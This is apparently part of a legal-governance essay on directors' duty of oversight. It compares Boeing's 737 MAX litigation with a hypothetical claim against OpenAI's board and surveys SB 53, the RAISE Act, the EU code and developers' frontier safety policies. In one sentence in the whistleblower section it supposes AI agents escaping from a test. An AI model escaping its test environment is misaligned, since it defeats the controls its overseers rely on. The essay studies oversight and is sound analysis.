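Before 2019, Boeing's main channel for safety concerns was its Safety Review Board, an internal body much like the Deployment Safety Board. Middle managers such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer handled the concerns it received. According to *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the Safety Review Board had "no link" to the directors.

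Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. In both crashes, new software that depended on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. The first crash killed all 189 people on board. Shareholders sued, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn again took their allegations as true.

The directors had approved the aircraft in August 2011. Three people who were present said no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe. Employees later complained about the pressure to produce the aircraft quickly, and one engineer wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Some of these complaints reached senior managers, but none reached the directors.

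After the first crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before contacting the directors. He told them the fleet was safe and did not mention the software. His later updates dealt mostly with production and the company's public image. He chose when to send them and what to include, and the directors did not press him for more.

Zurn held that the shareholders could pursue the directors both for having no reporting system and for ignoring the warning from the first crash. Boeing's audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The directors also followed the regulator's certification of the aircraft, but they did so to track schedules and revenue. Reports that management sent at its own discretion were not enough for a risk this important.

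Bad faith is usually the hardest part to show, but here the directors' own emails helped. After the second crash, one director proposed devoting an entire meeting to quality, which Zurn took as evidence that they had known what they should be doing. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

### Why such claims usually fail

The Caremark decision called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". One procedural obstacle is that the claim belongs to the company. A shareholder who wants to sue without first asking the directors to sue has to show, with specific facts, that a majority of them face a substantial likelihood of liability, and has to do so before getting full access to the evidence. Blue Bell's shareholder did this by first using a legal right to inspect company records.

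Someone suing the directors must also prove bad faith. Directors who set up a poor system or misjudge a warning have not necessarily acted in bad faith. In Stone v. Ritter, the company paid $50 million because bank employees had broken a federal reporting law, but the directors won because they had put a substantial compliance programme in place.

A second Boeing case shows how much a reporting system protects directors. In January 2024 a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. The directors had already created an aerospace safety committee, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). Shareholders devoted 95 pages to reports the directors had received about manufacturing, and argued that these were warnings the directors had ignored. Zurn dismissed the claim in August 2026. She reasoned that the reports showed directors doing their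 job, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) sets out the test the court applied to a warning. The warning must reach the directors and signal illegality or serious harm clearly enough that they plainly need to act. The directors must then consciously ignore it, and it must be closely connected to the harm that follows. Ervine, in *Duty of Oversight* (2026), adds that a general risk does not count as such a warning.

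Directors cannot have ignored a warning that never reached them, so when managers hide bad news, a plaintiff under this test has to argue that the directors had no real reporting system. If they had one and a manager kept something out of it, they will probably escape liability. That is fair to the directors, but it means that the duty of oversight does little about a chief executive who withholds information.

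Some claims survive a motion to dismiss. In September 2025 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a case against directors of Regions Financial, a bank holding company that had paid $191 million. In *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, Weinstein, Richter and Ranga describe the case as one about directors who were slow to stop unlawful conduct. Such a delay is easier to prove than bad faith about a risk nobody had explained to the directors.

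### OpenAI's directors under the same test

According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, so what follows is a hypothetical.

A court could well treat model safety as central to OpenAI, as food safety was to Blue Bell. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that where AI is essential to a company's operations, its directors must have reporting tailored to the risk. But Blue Bell and Boeing sold physical products in regulated industries, and the DSB began as a private arrangement. Delaware's courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks, and they dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers used to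 break into federal agencies.

The DSB was probably not a reporting system for OpenAI's directors. Like Boeing's Safety Review Board, it gathered the right kind of evidence but had no known duty to report it to directors. A director could ask what the DSB had approved, as Toner did about the three GPT-4 features. But Zurn did not accept a system that depended on managers choosing to report, and a system that depends on directors thinking to ask has much the same weakness.

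Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a derivative of an existing aircraft, so the regulator had to certify only what had changed. Under the sorting rule Altman described to senators, a model comparable to those already in use could similarly avoid heightened review. Both rules save much repeated testing, but they make safety depend on someone's judgement that the new version is similar enough. Boeing's directors never heard how doubtful that judgement was, and OpenAI's directors could have been in the same position over GPT-4 Turbo if Murati had not kept her screenshots.

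A plaintiff bringing an oversight claim over ChatGPT would be suing the directors who complained about its launch. The plaintiff could point out that in 2022 the board had no known safety committee and no published rule requiring reports. The plaintiff could also cite Toner's testimony that she was used to not being very well informed, since it suggests she knew the arrangement was inadequate. But the directors had asked for proof of DSB approvals and eventually dismissed Altman, so it would be very hard to persuade a judge that they had knowingly abandoned their duty.

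Since a 2023 case about McDonald's, Delaware has recognised that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. Stanford Law School explains that they must try in good faith to set up information systems and to report serious warnings to the directors. If Altman knew that Microsoft had bypassed the DSB in India and kept this to himself, the officers' duty would fit the complaint much better than the directors' duty would. A plaintiff would still have to prove that he acted in bad faith.

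A claim over the India test would face a further problem because Microsoft ran the test. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports a recent ruling that directors' oversight duty concerns the company's own compliance and does not extend to detecting misconduct by third parties. A plaintiff could reply that the DSB was OpenAI's procedure as well as Microsoft's. But nobody has shown that the test cost OpenAI any money, and ChatGPT made the company enormously valuable, so a court would have little to compensate in either case.

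### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

The directors governed a nonprofit when those launches took place, but that would not have excused them from oversight. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, Delaware measures nonprofit directors' duties by the standards it developed for ordinary companies. The difference is that nonprofit directors owe those duties to the charitable mission, even if it is vague, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024).

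That duty is hard to enforce. A nonprofit has no shareholders to bring a case like those against Blue Bell and Boeing, so in practice enforcement is mostly left to a state attorney general, who may have other priorities.

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders. Not For Private Gain warned before the restructuring that, by default, the directors would not have to put the mission above everything else. The attorneys general addressed this for safety and security issues, on which the company's certificate of incorporation now requires directors to consider only the mission. Lawfare argues that benefit corporations in general can use the public interest as a pretext while pursuing profit. A rule about what directors may consider also doesn't ensure that anyone gives them the facts.

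OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee that is briefed on major releases. Blue Bell and Boeing lacked this kind of committee, so a claim that OpenAI's directors have no reporting system would probably fail. A plaintiff might have a slightly stronger claim over the July 2026 intrusion by arguing that the briefings covered launches but left out failures during internal tests, though that would still be a difficult case after the second Boeing ruling.

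### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Stanford Law School, covered developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must periodically send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not require them to give those assessments to their directors.

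SB 53's whistleblower protections do give employees one way to warn the directors without relying on the chief executive. A large developer must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations of the law. It must share the reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or a director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

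This would not have helped much with the disputes of 2022 and 2023, because a quarterly report can arrive long after a launch, and neither Murati's complaint about GPT-4 Turbo nor the launch of ChatGPT involved an obvious catastrophic danger. The line would be more useful to an employee who had seen AI agents escape from a test and thought managers were taking it too lightly.

The law may also strengthen future claims in Delaware. Judges will usually defer to directors if safety testing is only a business matter, but once a statute requires it, a failure to monitor looks more like the missing food safety reports at Blue Bell. For this reason, Stanford Law School advises company lawyers to present the control of self-improving AI to directors as a legal and safety obligation.

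Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It does not appear to require any report to directors.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers directors in the most detail. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Under the chapter, signatories should assign oversight of severe risks to a suitable level of the organisation, such as a risk or audit committee of the directors. They should also assign someone to provide assurance to those directors, or to another independent body, that the company's risk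 management is adequate.

Under the code's preferred arrangement, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. OpenAI's management in 2023 would not have fit this arrangement, because Mira Murati led research, product and safety together. An executive who was not responsible for launching a product would find it easier to bring the directors bad news about it.

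Even so, the code covers the company's risk management as a whole. It does not entitle directors to hear about every release beforehand, and a company could comply without telling them about a small trial abroad.

### What other developers have promised

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have each published a policy for their most capable models. They revise these policies often, and the table compares the versions they published in 2025.

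| Developer and policy | Who decides on release | What directors or trustees receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The decision, the report on the model's capabilities and the feedback on it | Before the company goes ahead |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | An internal governance body, after reviewing the safety case | No specified report to the directors of Alphabet, its parent company | Not specified |
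| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | General oversight by the directors, with no list of documents | Not specified |

Anthropic's 2025 policy was the only one of the three that clearly promised advance notice to the directors. It also promised notice to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of them. The promise applied when management had decided that a model's existing safeguards were sufficient for its capabilities. Neither the directors nor the Trust had to approve the release, but they would have known about it in time to ask questions, unlike OpenAI's outside directors with ChatGPT. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording does not show what its directors are told today.

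Google DeepMind relied on councils of its own staff and executives, and its framework didn't say when a disagreement inside them had to reach a director. In that respect, the councils resemble the DSB. Such councils can still review a model carefully, and Alphabet's directors could hardly study every model in so large a business.

Microsoft's framework was subject to internal audit and oversight by the company's directors, but it set no schedule or triggers for reporting. It allowed officers to approve a model and the directors to learn of it months later in a general update. Microsoft has since issued a 2026 edition.

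### An auditor who reports to the directors

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that frontier AI developers set up a permanent internal audit team. Many large companies already employ internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work. These auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the directors, usually through an audit committee. Schuett argues that such a team would give an AI developer's directors a more accurate picture of its risks, and that whistleblowers could also take their concerns to it.

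In 2022, an auditor at OpenAI without much knowledge of machine learning could have compared a list of releases with the DSB's approvals. The comparison would have shown how many of the three GPT-4 features the board had approved. It might also have revealed the India test, if Microsoft had agreed to show OpenAI where it was using the model.

Schuett acknowledges several objections. Audits add friction, which matters to a company trying to launch before its rivals. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for instance by influencing their budget or their careers. The quality of an audit also depends on the auditors' ability. Someone who can confirm that a safety test took place may be unable to tell whether it was the right test, and directors who receive a clean report may then worry less than they should.

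The last objection is serious for new kinds of danger, where even specialists disagree about what to measure. It is weaker for the disputes about the DSB, which were mostly about whether a review had happened and what the reviewers had decided. Timing is a bigger limitation, because auditors usually examine controls periodically. They might have discovered after the launch that Altman had not told the directors about ChatGPT, but the directors would still have needed a rule requiring him to tell them beforehand.
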